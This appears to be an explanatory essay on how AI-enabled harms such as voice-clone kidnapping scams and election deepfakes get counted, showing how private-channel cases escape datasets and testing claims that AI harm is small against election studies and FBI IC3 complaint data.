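# Measuring AI harms in public posts, private messages and phone calls

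## What has to be counted, and how cases go missing

People have used generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video, to defraud, impersonate and harass others. Researchers, governments and companies have tried to estimate the harm, and their estimates differ widely, partly because they look in different places. Some of the harm happens publicly on social media and news sites, but some happens in phone calls and private messages, which leave few traces for anyone outside the conversation.

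Two events from 2026 show the difference. On January 3, US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. Within 20 minutes of President Trump's announcement, a man in Spain who goes by Ian Weber had made a picture of the arrest with Google's image generator and posted it on X, from an account with fewer than 100 followers. Millions of people saw it, according to a report by the news agency AFP in Malay Mail (2026). AFP and other agencies soon exposed the fake, helped by an invisible watermark that Google's tools embed in their output. A separate fact-check, Fact Crescendo's *Viral Image of Maduro's Arrest Is AI-Generated, Capture Is Real*, traced the picture to Weber's post, as anyone with a browser could have done.

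In May, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from a number with her own area code. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and then she heard what she thought was her daughter in a panic. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*). Her daughter had been at work all along. The call became public because Del Mastro talked to reporters and then, on July 29, appeared before a US Senate committee, which few people who receive such calls do. The witness list for the Senate Aging Committee's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) lists her as "Victim of AI-Enabled Scam".

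### What counts as one case

An AI-enabled harm is harm to a person or group in which someone used an AI system to make, personalise or deliver the harmful act. Del Mastro's loss fits this definition if the voice was synthetic. Weber's picture is a harder case, because the picture was false but the arrest was real, and it is not obvious who suffered from seeing it. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from safety engineering between a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm, and harm itself, which is the "adverse lived experiences" that follow from a system's use. Euronews (2026) counted more than 4.6 million views of another fake picture of Maduro, in white pyjamas on a military plane. Those views measure how far a hazard spread, not how much harm it caused.

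The unit matters as much as the definition. One can count attempts, victims or dollars lost, and the three can move in different directions. Suppose scammers place 10,000 calls with cloned voices, and 50 people pay $5,000 each, for a total of $250,000. If the scammers place twice as many calls the next year and half as many people pay $5,000, attempts double while victims and dollars lost halve. Published figures use different units. The $893 million that the FBI reported for AI-related scams in 2025, cited in the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026), is a dollar total, while the 12% that Arshad quotes from a Gallup survey is a share of scams, so comparing them requires further assumptions. Dollar totals also leave out harms such as trauma. Months after the call, Del Mastro told the senators that she remained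 "completely traumatized", according to WFMD's *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026).

The last distinction is between public and private channels. Outsiders can collect the content of a public channel, such as open social media posts, websites and news. Only the participants, and sometimes the operator, can see the content of a private channel, such as calls, texts, direct messages and closed groups. A single platform can have both. Weber posted his picture publicly on X, then explained himself to AFP in direct messages on the same service. The studies that found little AI-made deception in recent elections drew much of their evidence from public channels.

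### Whether AI was used, and whether it mattered

Fake kidnapping calls are older than voice cloning. In 2017 the FBI said that law enforcement had known of the scam for at least two decades, according to AARP. The caller needed only a telephone and a recording. In the FBI's description, relayed by WHDH, the caller plays a recording of a woman screaming, the victim blurts out a child's name ("Mary, are you okay?"), and the caller uses the name from then on. Inquirer News' *Authorities warn virtual kidnapping scams are on the rise* (2017) describes Valerie Sobel, who heard what she took to be her daughter screaming, calling her Mom and begging for help, and who wired $4,000. Her case came years before a company offered instant voice cloning for $5 a month.

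Sobel's account is very close to Del Mastro's. In the 2026 call, the man also asked early on whether the daughter was prone to panic attacks, a question that would prepare a parent to hear her in any frightened voice. This doesn't show that Del Mastro heard an actor, and a clone may well be the likelier explanation now that clones are cheap to make. But a mother could recognize her child's voice in either case, so we can't tell from her recognition which explanation is true.

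Proving that a call used a cloned voice doesn't show how much harm the AI added. Counterfactual harm is the part of an AI-enabled harm that would not have happened without AI. Suppose a gang used to place 600 fake kidnapping calls a month with an actress, and 2% of the people it called paid, for 12 victims a month. With cloning software, the gang places 1,000 calls and 3% pay, for 30 victims. All 30 are victims of AI-enabled harm, but the counterfactual harm is 18 victims, some due to a more convincing voice and some to the extra calls. If the gang gave up another fraud to make time for the new calls, the net increase in harm would be smaller. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about monitoring in general, that a full analysis has to subtract the harm that AI displaced.

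Both quantities are useful. A bank that wants to train its staff needs to know how many customers will hear a cloned voice. A legislator who wants to know what a ban on cloning tools would prevent needs the counterfactual figure. That figure is smaller and much harder to estimate, because nobody observes the calls the gang would have made without the software.

### Four filters between an event and a dataset

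Criminologists have worked on a version of this problem for well over a century. They call the crime that never reaches the official figures the "dark figure". *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) describes it as events that count as crimes by some criteria but do not appear in the statistics. The encyclopedia entry *Statistics* breaks it down into crime that is "undetected, unreported, unacted upon, or unrecorded". AI-enabled harm can go uncounted in the same ways, and also when a case appears in the crime statistics with no sign that AI played a part.

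A case has to pass four filters before it appears in a dataset of AI harms.

1. **Someone notices it.** A person whose face a classmate has put into a sexual deepfake, an AI-made likeness, may never learn that it is going round a closed group.
2. **Someone recognises the AI.** Here the evidence is fairly good. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service. In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They typically took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. In another, 300 listeners had to label single clips as real or AI-made, and they caught the clones only 60.8% of the time. Those listeners knew that some of the voices were fake. A parent who picks up the phone at breakfast does not.
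3. **Someone reports it.** Victims may feel ashamed, or see no point. 
4. **Someone records it.** In 2020 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) described a father named Schildhorn, who heard his son's voice in a scam call and found out in time. He tried to involve the police, who told him there was little they could do, since the callers probably used burner phones and he had lost no money. A case like that can pass the first three filters and stop at the fourth.

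Each filter lets through some share of the cases that reach it, so the shares multiply:

**recorded cases = true cases × noticing rate × recognition rate × reporting rate × recording rate**

The formula holds only if each rate is measured among the cases that passed the previous filter. The reporting rate here is the share of people who report among those who noticed the harm and recognised the AI, which may be quite different from the share of all fraud victims who report. Anyone who multiplies a recognition rate from one study by a general reporting rate from another is assuming that the two groups report at the same rate. The order of the filters can also change. A victim may report a fraud without suspecting AI, and a bank investigator may spot the clone a month later. The arithmetic still works if the analyst reorders the rates to match. Mengesha and colleagues use a longer chain of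 six stages (detection, attribution, recording, reporting, capture by the database, and scope), and the losses multiply there too.

### Two thousand invented cases

Take 1,000 AI-enabled harms in public channels and 1,000 in private ones. The rates below are made up, to show how the formula behaves.

| Filter | Public: rate | Public: cases left | Private: rate | Private: cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
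| Start | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| Noticed | 90% | 900 | 80% | 800 |
| Recognised as AI | 80% | 720 | 40% | 320 |
| Reported | 50% | 360 | 20% | 64 |
| Recorded | 50% | 180 | 25% | 16 |

The dataset holds 196 cases, and 92% of them come from public channels, although the harm is split evenly between public and private channels. Four moderate losses in a row leave only 16 of 1,000 private cases in the dataset. This error is called observability bias, and it arises because some harms are more likely to be seen and recorded than others.

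Now suppose that platforms get better at removing public fakes, and the people behind 500 of the public cases switch to calls and direct messages. The total is still 2,000 cases, but the remaining 500 public cases yield 90 records and the 1,500 private ones yield 24, so the dataset shrinks from 196 records to 114. Anyone who read it as a trend would wrongly conclude that harm had fallen by 42% in a year. Private cases would have to rise from 1,500 to 6,625 before the dataset got back to 196 records, so the count could fall even if total cases had more than tripled.

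The private part need not be huge. The example's estimate of 1,000 true cases from 16 private records depends on its assumed combined private rate of 1.6%. At 3.2%, the estimate would be 500. If private cases passed the filters as easily as public ones, at 18%, it would be 89, and the hidden part would hardly be worth a research programme. For most kinds of AI-enabled harm, nobody has measured these rates well.

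### Counts that come out too high

The formula includes only losses, but real datasets also gain cases that they should not have. One way is repetition, since a striking public fake attracts several fact-checks and many news stories, and each can become an entry. Weber's picture had at least three separate write-ups that any database editor could have found, from AFP, Fact Crescendo and EBU Spotlight (*Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that the public collections it draws on may list related events separately.

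Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which gathers news reports automatically, for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 full matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem. This type of harm differs from fraud, but the counting works the same way. A single entry can also represent many cases. In another database, 12 matching entries for the same year represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because two of the entries described whole populations of users. A chart of entries per year from either source would be nearly meaningless as a measure of how often the harm occurred.

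Press attention also distorts the count. When AI is in the news, editors run more stories about it and volunteers submit more of them, so the count rises whether or not harm does. As the technology becomes ordinary, events such as cloned-voice scams stop being news and the count falls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists both effects among the biases of the AI Incident Database, the best-known collection of this kind. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) concludes that such data reflect reporting habits more than how often incidents happen.

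Because of these errors, a count of known cases is a lower bound on the true number only if someone has removed the duplicates and checked each case. Analysts often treat such counts as lower bounds, and Mengesha and colleagues call theirs a hard lower bound. Their own drop from 77 to three shows that the raw count is not one.

Checking a case includes checking whether AI was used, and victims can be wrong about that in both directions. In Barrington and colleagues' study, listeners judged only 67.4% of real voices correctly and called the rest, about a third, AI-made. At the study's error rates, if 100 of 1,000 impersonation calls used a clone, listeners would flag 61 of the clones and 293 of the 900 human voices, for a total of 354 "AI" calls. The errors would cancel if clones made up about 45% of calls. Below that share, victims' impressions would overstate the use of AI, and above it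 they would understate it.

Real victims almost certainly behave differently from the listeners in the experiment, who had to choose between two labels. Many people who lose money to a caller never ask themselves what kind of voice it was, so they will not blame AI for a human voice, but they will miss every clone. Clones have also improved since 2024, and *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that unaided listening is not enough to detect them under realistic conditions. Survey figures may undercount AI scams, as Arshad suggests, because victims do not always realise that AI was involved. But while clones are a minority of scam calls, victims who mistake even a modest share of human voices for AI can add more false cases than the number of clones that people miss. News stories about cloned voices give victims a reason to make this mistake.

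## Testing a claim that AI harms are small

The best-known claim that AI has done less harm than people feared concerns the 2024 elections. Up to two billion people could vote that year, and in January the World Economic Forum had called misinformation, made worse by AI, the most severe short-term risk in the world. After the elections, several groups reviewed the evidence and concluded that AI had made little difference. They published their figures and their doubts, so outsiders can check each premise of the claim.

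### The claim in its holders' terms

WIRED set out to track "every instance" of AI use in and around the 2024 election campaigns (Elliott, 2024, *How AI is Impacting Elections Around the World*). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, then reviewed all 78 cases on WIRED's list for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases, which included chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, parodies, and campaigns that used AI openly, such as a Californian candidate with laryngitis who typed messages for a clone of his own voice to read out. The other 39 were meant to deceive viewers. For each of those, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor, and the estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars.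 They concluded that AI had not fundamentally changed political misinformation.

Simon and Altay (2025) reached much the same view in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, based on a longer review of the research. They argue that commentators overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more. They conclude that the evidence "rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections" but not subtler ones.

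Two institutions that did their own monitoring agreed. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the major elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*. In January 2025 one of them, Sam Stockwell, told a parliamentary committee that they had found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on results anywhere in 2024.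 His *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* gives the low volume of AI fakes and the partisanship of their audiences as the main reasons.

All of these people were talking about election results or political misinformation. None of them said that AI-enabled harm in general is small.

### Premises that depend on what somebody found

Any count of known cases is open to observability bias, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. In a note to their essay, they write that the small number could mean that deepfakes were a smaller problem than people expected, or that "the database has many missing entries". They lean towards the first explanation, partly because a list kept by the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, had a similar total. The fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* reports 133 deepfakes in 30 countries.

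The agreement between the two lists is not very reassuring, because they found their cases in similar ways. WIRED's list holds known uses and GMF's *Spitting Images* covers "significant deepfake campaigns", so a deepfake sent to a few hundred phones would probably not qualify for either. Later work has the same limit. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) merges two of the main trackers and describes their material as uses that "came to public attention". The IPIE (2025), an international panel of researchers on the information environment, built its database from global media and announced in a press release that campaigns were widely adopting generative AI. Simon and Altay could accept this and still hold that AI changed few votes, because they were judging effects and the IPIE was counting uses.

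Press coverage is also uneven between countries. The technology site Rest of World started its own tracker in April 2024 because newsrooms were likely to focus on the US, the UK and the EU, according to GIJN's *How Rest of World Tracks AI Use in 2024 Elections*.

Missing cases affect the split between deceptive and harmless uses as well as the total. A candidate who clones his own voice because he has laryngitis is more willing to tell people than someone who clones an opponent's voice. The finding that half of the cases were harmless may therefore reflect which uses people disclose as much as which uses are common. If journalists missed 100 deceptive cases, counting them would lower the harmless share from 50% to 22%.

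Meta's figure is limited in a different way. It covers only what Clegg describes as "what we've monitored across our services", and the 1% is a share of only the content that fact-checkers had rated. Meta can't read WhatsApp messages, because end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read them. Clegg also mentions that fake videos about the US election, which American intelligence linked to Russia, were posted on X and Telegram instead of Meta's apps, so Meta's count leaves them out.

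The Turing Institute counted viral cases, which are visible almost by definition, and Stockwell describes the method as close monitoring of "open-source literature". The numbers also varied by country. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* quotes the institute's later report, which found "far higher", though still moderate, volumes in the US campaign.

Some cases were also wrongly attributed to AI, and an auditor who only looks for missing cases won't find these errors. Kapoor and Narayanan found that WIRED had listed one video as AI-made when it showed a hired actor. In Britain, people accused a real parliamentary candidate of not existing because his profile picture looked edited with AI, and he received online abuse over it.

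### The comparison with cheap fakes

A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting or relabelling real footage. In India in 2024, an editor removed the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content in the misinformation it documented about the US election. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the ratio in Bangladesh was over 20 to one. Simon and Altay also cite Logically Facts, whose fact-checkers found AI in 1.35% (about 23) of their 1,695 checks.

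These ratios are more reliable than the raw counts. If fact-checkers miss half of all fakes, the counts are too low but the ratio between two kinds of fake is unchanged. The ratio of cheap fakes to AI fakes is too high only if fact-checkers miss AI fakes more often, which is plausible, since a good AI fake carries fewer signs of tampering than a crude edit. If they caught every cheap fake but only 40% of the AI fakes, the American ratio would drop from seven to one to 2.8 to one. For the two kinds to have been equally common, fact-checkers who caught every cheap fake would have had to miss six out of every seven AI fakes. That seems unlikely for political content in public channels, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to private ones, where fact-checkers see only what people forward to them.

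### Premises that would survive a larger hidden part

Other parts of the argument don't rest on collected cases. The most important is the claim that mass persuasion rarely works. Simon and Altay cite a pooled analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections. They also cite an experiment that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and moved turnout only slightly. In a third study, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and detected no change in turnout, knowledge or opinions of the candidates. The experimenters decided who saw what and then compared the groups, so the results don't depend on how many fakes a journalist could find.

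They also argue that demand for political falsehood limits AI's effect. People who consume a lot of it mostly seek it out because it fits what they already think, and they had plenty to choose from before AI. More supply mainly gives the same people more to choose from. The evidence comes from surveys and studies of browsing, so again, finding many previously undetected deepfakes wouldn't change it.

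The argument that AI adds little harm when a cheap substitute exists is nearly as safe. If a liar could have hired a voice actor for $300, the extra harm from using AI is small, even if the lie did damage. But Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of doing without AI for the 39 deceptive cases on WIRED's list, so their result extends to unreported cases only if those are similar. A fake speech by a politician probably costs the same to stage whether or not anyone reports it. A live conversation in the cloned voice of a voter's neighbour would be much harder to stage without AI, and would seldom reach such a list.

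| Premise | Where the evidence comes from | Would many hidden cases weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| There were few AI fakes | Lists of known cases, fact-checks, company monitoring | Yes |
| Half of AI uses were not deceptive | WIRED's 78 cases | Yes, since deceivers avoid publicity |
| Cheap fakes were far more common | Fact-checkers' files | Only if AI fakes escape notice much more often |
| Substitutes without AI were cheap | Cost estimates for 39 cases | Only if the hidden cases are of another kind |
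| People seek out falsehoods they agree with | Surveys and browsing studies | No |
| Mass persuasion has little effect on votes | Randomised field experiments | No |

With the first two rows removed, the experiments still give the claim about elections good support, even without WIRED's list. But those experiments tested attempts to win people over. They didn't test telling supporters that they needn't vote, or giving them the wrong date, which people could fall for without changing which side they support.

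### What the review says about private messages

Simon and Altay acknowledge missing data more openly than some people who quote them. They mention private messaging twice in their review of 2024, citing a study of viral WhatsApp messages in India that found AI content in about 1% of them, and a South African study in which a handful of poorly made AI videos spread on both open platforms and "closed messaging platforms". They then write, "We certainly need (much) better data before drawing firm conclusions." In their conclusion, they call the empirical evidence thin in some respects and note that independent researchers have less and less access to data from platforms and AI companies.

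They end with a research agenda of 27 questions. One is about how common AI-generated information is "in online spaces relevant to elections", which could include a family WhatsApp group, but none mentions private messaging by name. The omission is reasonable if their main argument is right, because they don't need a full count to conclude that AI didn't swing elections. They argue that effects on the scale people feared would have left clearer traces, such as gaps between polls and results or odd turnout. This is a good test because it could pick up the effects of private chats as well as posts on X. But polls are often wrong by a few points for ordinary reasons, so the test would miss an effect smaller than that.

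The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, is more worried. Its researchers point out that the design of encrypted platforms limits oversight, and that the extent of foreign interference in the 2016 presidential race became clear only years later. The Turing Institute's recommendations suggest that it also found the lack of data a problem. Intersec (2025) reports that the institute's researchers wanted a rule requiring social media platforms to give access to data on harmful disinformation campaigns.

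### The Biden robocall

The best-known AI deception of the American campaign was a phone call. On January 21, 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, voters received a recorded call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them not to vote in it. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that a New Orleans street magician hired by a political consultant made the audio in 20 minutes for $1.

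The call became known within hours, partly because the consultant had made the calls appear to come from the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. People called her to find out what was going on, and she talked to reporters. PolitiFact published a fact-check the next day. New Hampshire's attorney general later estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls had gone out.

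The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, responded quickly. On February 8 it declared AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, and it later fined the consultant $6 million. State prosecutors charged him with felonies, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the call kept anyone at home, because a recipient would have to believe that the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote. I think that sets the bar unfairly high, since American politicians often record automated calls and a listener only had to believe that Biden had recorded this one. Their stronger point is that the consultant used a fixed recording, which a voice impersonator could have made about as easily. If one recipient in fifty stayed home, the call prevented between 100 and 500 votes, in a primary that Biden won as a write-in candidate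 by tens of thousands. Those people would still have been harmed, but the result would not have changed.

### How many such calls would stay unknown

Tuquero writes that the robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it, but a journalist can know only that no similar call came to light. In *AI-pocalypse Now*, an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, Carr and Köhler (2024) similarly observe that the deceptions in New Hampshire and in Taiwan's election were quickly uncovered. Their examples would not include any deception that was never uncovered, so we can infer little about other deceptions from how quickly these were found.

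The chance that a campaign stays unknown depends heavily on its size. Suppose that each person who gets a fake call has a 1 in 2,000 chance (an invented figure) of doing something that brings it to public notice, such as ringing a party official or a newspaper. If a campaign makes n calls, the chance that it stays unknown is (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 50,000 fake calls, divided among campaigns in four ways.

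| How the 50,000 calls go out | Chance that a given campaign becomes known | Campaigns known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 campaigns of 25,000 calls | almost 100% | 2 of 2 |
| 10 campaigns of 5,000 calls | 92% | 9 of 10 |
| 100 campaigns of 500 calls | 22% | 22 of 100 |
| 50,000 separate calls | 0.05% | 25 of 50,000 |

The best reason to think that no large AI phone campaign went unnoticed in 2024 is that changing a national result requires reaching many people, and calls to that many people are hard to keep quiet. This isn't conclusive. If each recipient had a 1 in 20,000 chance of making the call public, a campaign of 5,000 calls would stay unknown 78% of the time, and callers could lower the chance of exposure by choosing people who distrust officials or don't speak the language of the local press. We can't work out the actual chance from a single discovered call.

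Small contests are more exposed because a few hundred calls can matter in a town election, and Stockwell notes that fewer fact-checkers and security officials watch local races. He lists robocalls that falsely announce polling station closures as a future risk.

Fraud is in the bottom row of the table. The man who phoned Deborah Del Mastro needed to deceive only one person to collect $5,400. Thousands of such calls could add up to a large sum without any single loss being big enough to attract notice, so the argument used to defend the election claim does not work for a claim that voice fraud is rare.

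### From 2024 to the 2026 midterms

Much of the evidence above comes from AI tools that are now more than two years old, so its conclusions may be out of date. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) reviewed 2025 elections and found people misusing AI for financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and disinformation that was harder to debunk than before.

For the US midterms of November 2026, political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026). About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found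 220 videos made at least partly with AI by October 11, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI.

The multiple of 3,000 is somewhat suspect. It implies that campaigns spent about $62,000 on such ads in 2024, when online ads on Google and Meta for the presidential race alone cost $1.35 billion. Campaigns may really have held back, since Simon and Altay's review cites a manual search of both companies' ad archives that found no widespread use of AI to deceive voters in the 2024 general election. People may also have looked harder in 2026 or applied a broader definition, and because the 2024 figure is so small, either change would produce an enormous multiple.

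The two midterm counts cover advertising. A paid ad usually leaves a trace because somebody bought space for it, whereas a voice message passed around a church group leaves none. The counts also combine ads that used AI in place of stock footage with one that made a Texas Senate candidate appear to deliver a fabricated monologue. Spending measures how widely campaigns used AI, but it can't show how many voters an ad misled or whether it changed any votes. The claim that campaigns barely use AI is out of date. The counts don't weaken the argument that political ads change few votes, because that argument never depended on AI ads being rare.

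### Stretching the claim to fraud and sexual abuse

WIRED's list included four cases in which scammers used deepfake videos of politicians to take people's money. Kapoor and Narayanan treated these as outside the scope of their essay because scams have very different dynamics and a more sophisticated video could be more convincing. Of the remaining 74 cases, 39 were not deceptive. Kapoor and Narayanan also name non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material as real dangers of AI. Simon and Altay warn that too much attention to elections can distract from harassment with fake nudes, most of which target women and girls. So the two best-known statements of the claim exclude harms that other people sometimes apply it to.

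The reasons behind the claim also apply poorly to scam calls and sexual deepfakes. The argument from demand doesn't apply to a call from a kidnapper, because nobody seeks one out. Mass persuasion is hard, but a scammer can do well with one success in a thousand. A sexual deepfake can do harm without convincing anyone. Several of the female British politicians whose faces appeared in such videos told journalists that they felt distressed and sick, though viewers may well have known that the videos were fake.

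The argument from cheap substitutes applies in part to fraud. A few hundred dollars is a small expense for one video aimed at a million viewers, but a gang imitating 10,000 different daughters would pay $3 million at $300 each. At $1 each, which is what the Biden recording cost, it would pay $10,000. However, the kidnapping gangs of 2017 used the same recording of a scream for everyone, so the saving matters only to the extent that the right voice works better than any frightened voice. AI may still turn out to have increased fraud only a little, and the election studies can't settle whether it has.

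### A checklist for "small harm" claims

1. **Write out the exact claim.** Note the harm, the place, the period and the unit. "AI did not decide the 2024 elections" and "AI does little harm" need different evidence.
2. **For each figure, work out who had to notice a case for it to count.** If the answer is a journalist, a fact-checker or a platform's moderators, the figure mostly describes public channels.
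3. **Remove the premises that rest on such counts and see what is left.** The election claim survives this. A claim that rests only on a short list of incidents does not.
4. **Estimate how much hidden harm it would take to overturn the claim, and whether that much could stay hidden.** Harm that needs a large audience is hard to conceal. Harm done to one person at a time is easy to conceal.
5. **Check whether sources that agree are independent.** Two lists compiled from the news are closer to one source than to two.
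6. **Look for errors that inflate the figure.** These include duplicates, real material that someone mistook for AI, and views or dollars spent presented as harm. Someone who says the hidden part is huge owes an estimate of it, just as someone who says it is small does.
7. **Compare the date of the evidence with the date of the claim.** Spending on AI-made political ads went from almost nothing to $187 million between two American elections.
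8. **If the claim has moved to a new kind of harm, test each reason again.** Ask whether the harm needs a mass audience, whether the victim has to want or believe the message, and what the same act would cost per victim without AI.

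## Fraud complaints and bank reports

People who lose money to a scam may complain to the police, a regulator or a bank. Their complaints can reveal what happened in phone calls and direct messages that journalists and fact-checkers can't access. But the people who receive these complaints know only what the victim noticed and chose to tell them.

### From a web form to $893 million

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has collected complaints since 2000, and anyone can file one on its website. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and give each one a single crime type, such as investment fraud or extortion, along with an adjusted loss. The "AI Related" label is instead a descriptor, a tag for the tool or medium behind a crime, which IC3 first recorded in 2025. It applies to any complaint that "contains a reference to artificial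 intelligence". The definition doesn't require anyone to confirm that a scammer used AI, and the FBI doesn't say whether analysts or a keyword search find the references.

In 2025 IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) carried the AI label, with losses of $893 million (4.3%). The average loss was about $39,900 per AI complaint, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Much of the difference arises because investment fraud, one of the costliest types, makes up 19% of AI complaints but only 7% of all complaints.

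The share of complaints that mention AI varies a lot by crime:

| Crime type | AI complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | AI losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | 3.5% | $1.4 million | 5.2% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
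| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Tech support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |

Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment, has the lowest share in this table. Chatbots are good at writing such emails, but the accountant who receives one sees an ordinary email and may not suspect AI. Scammers may also need AI less for a short message than for a long romance scam. The complaints can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because IC3 learns about the AI only if the victim mentions it.

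The FBI takes a firmer view of investment fraud, comparing the $632 million in AI-related losses with the $8.6 billion total and concluding that "many victims do not realize" how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, since someone who has only exchanged texts with a scammer has little evidence of whether AI wrote them. But the comparison alone can't establish it, because the gap would be the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which account for $7.2 billion of the losses, largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. Some of those workers surely use chatbots, but nobody can tell from the complaints how many.

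There is better evidence that victims often don't notice the fraud itself, which keeps them from filing complaints. In a 2025 operation, the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed, according to SecureWorld's *AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026).

AI came up in 1.6% of complaints from people aged 60 and over and 2.7% of those from people under 18. Scammers may use AI more often against young people, or older victims may be less likely to suspect it. Older people still reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, about 39%.

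### Why the AI total is not quite a floor

SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the true number is higher. The total very likely misses some cases, but the AI label can also be applied to scams that didn't use AI. Some scammers sell shares in AI trading robots that don't exist, and a victim who describes the robot in a complaint has referred to AI even if the scammer never used it.

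The total for AI-related losses may include scams in which AI was only the sales pitch. These could make up a large part of it, because investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, describes false claims about AI products as increasingly common, including promises that AI will boost people's earnings. If AI was only the sales pitch in a quarter of the investment losses, removing them would cut the total from $893 million to $735 million, but nobody has published the actual share. Victims who wrongly suspect a cloned voice would also inflate the total.

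The $893 million is the total loss reported in complaints that mention AI. It probably understates AI-enabled fraud, because the AI-enabled fraud missed among $20 billion of other losses could easily outweigh the false matches. This is a judgment about the likely size of the two errors, so someone who needs a strict minimum should first read a sample of the complaints and remove the bait cases.

The label also gives very little information about particular forms of fraud. The FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at over $5 million in 2025, equal to about 930 losses the size of Deborah Del Mastro's $5,400. The FBI doesn't make clear whether the figure covers only cases with a suspected voice clone. Each complaint can have only one crime type. The FBI counts scams that exploit family ties as confidence and romance fraud, but an analyst could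 reasonably file a fake kidnapping as extortion.

### The missing 8,868 complaints

The FBI also breaks the AI complaints down by crime type. The complaints in that table add up to 13,496, which is 8,868 (40%) short of the headline figure. The losses add up to $799 million, which is $95 million (11%) short. The FBI doesn't explain the gap. Its table for all complaints also falls short, adding up to 768,452 of 1,008,597 complaints (24% short).

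The simplest explanation for the shortfall is that many complaints never received a crime type, perhaps because no analyst reviewed them or they described no recognisable crime. That would fit the small sums, as the missing AI complaints average about $10,700 each, roughly a quarter of the average for all AI complaints. But it conflicts with the FBI's definition, which makes the AI label available only after someone has selected a crime type. Double counting can't be the cause, since it would make the tables add up to too much.

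Another mismatch in the report supports the simple explanation. The AI section counts 7,623 complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, with losses of $659 million, while the cryptocurrency section counts 8,712 such complaints, with losses of $742 million. Both gaps would follow if the AI breakdown included only complaints with a crime type and the cryptocurrency section also included those without one. The FBI could settle this with a footnote explaining which complaints each section counts.

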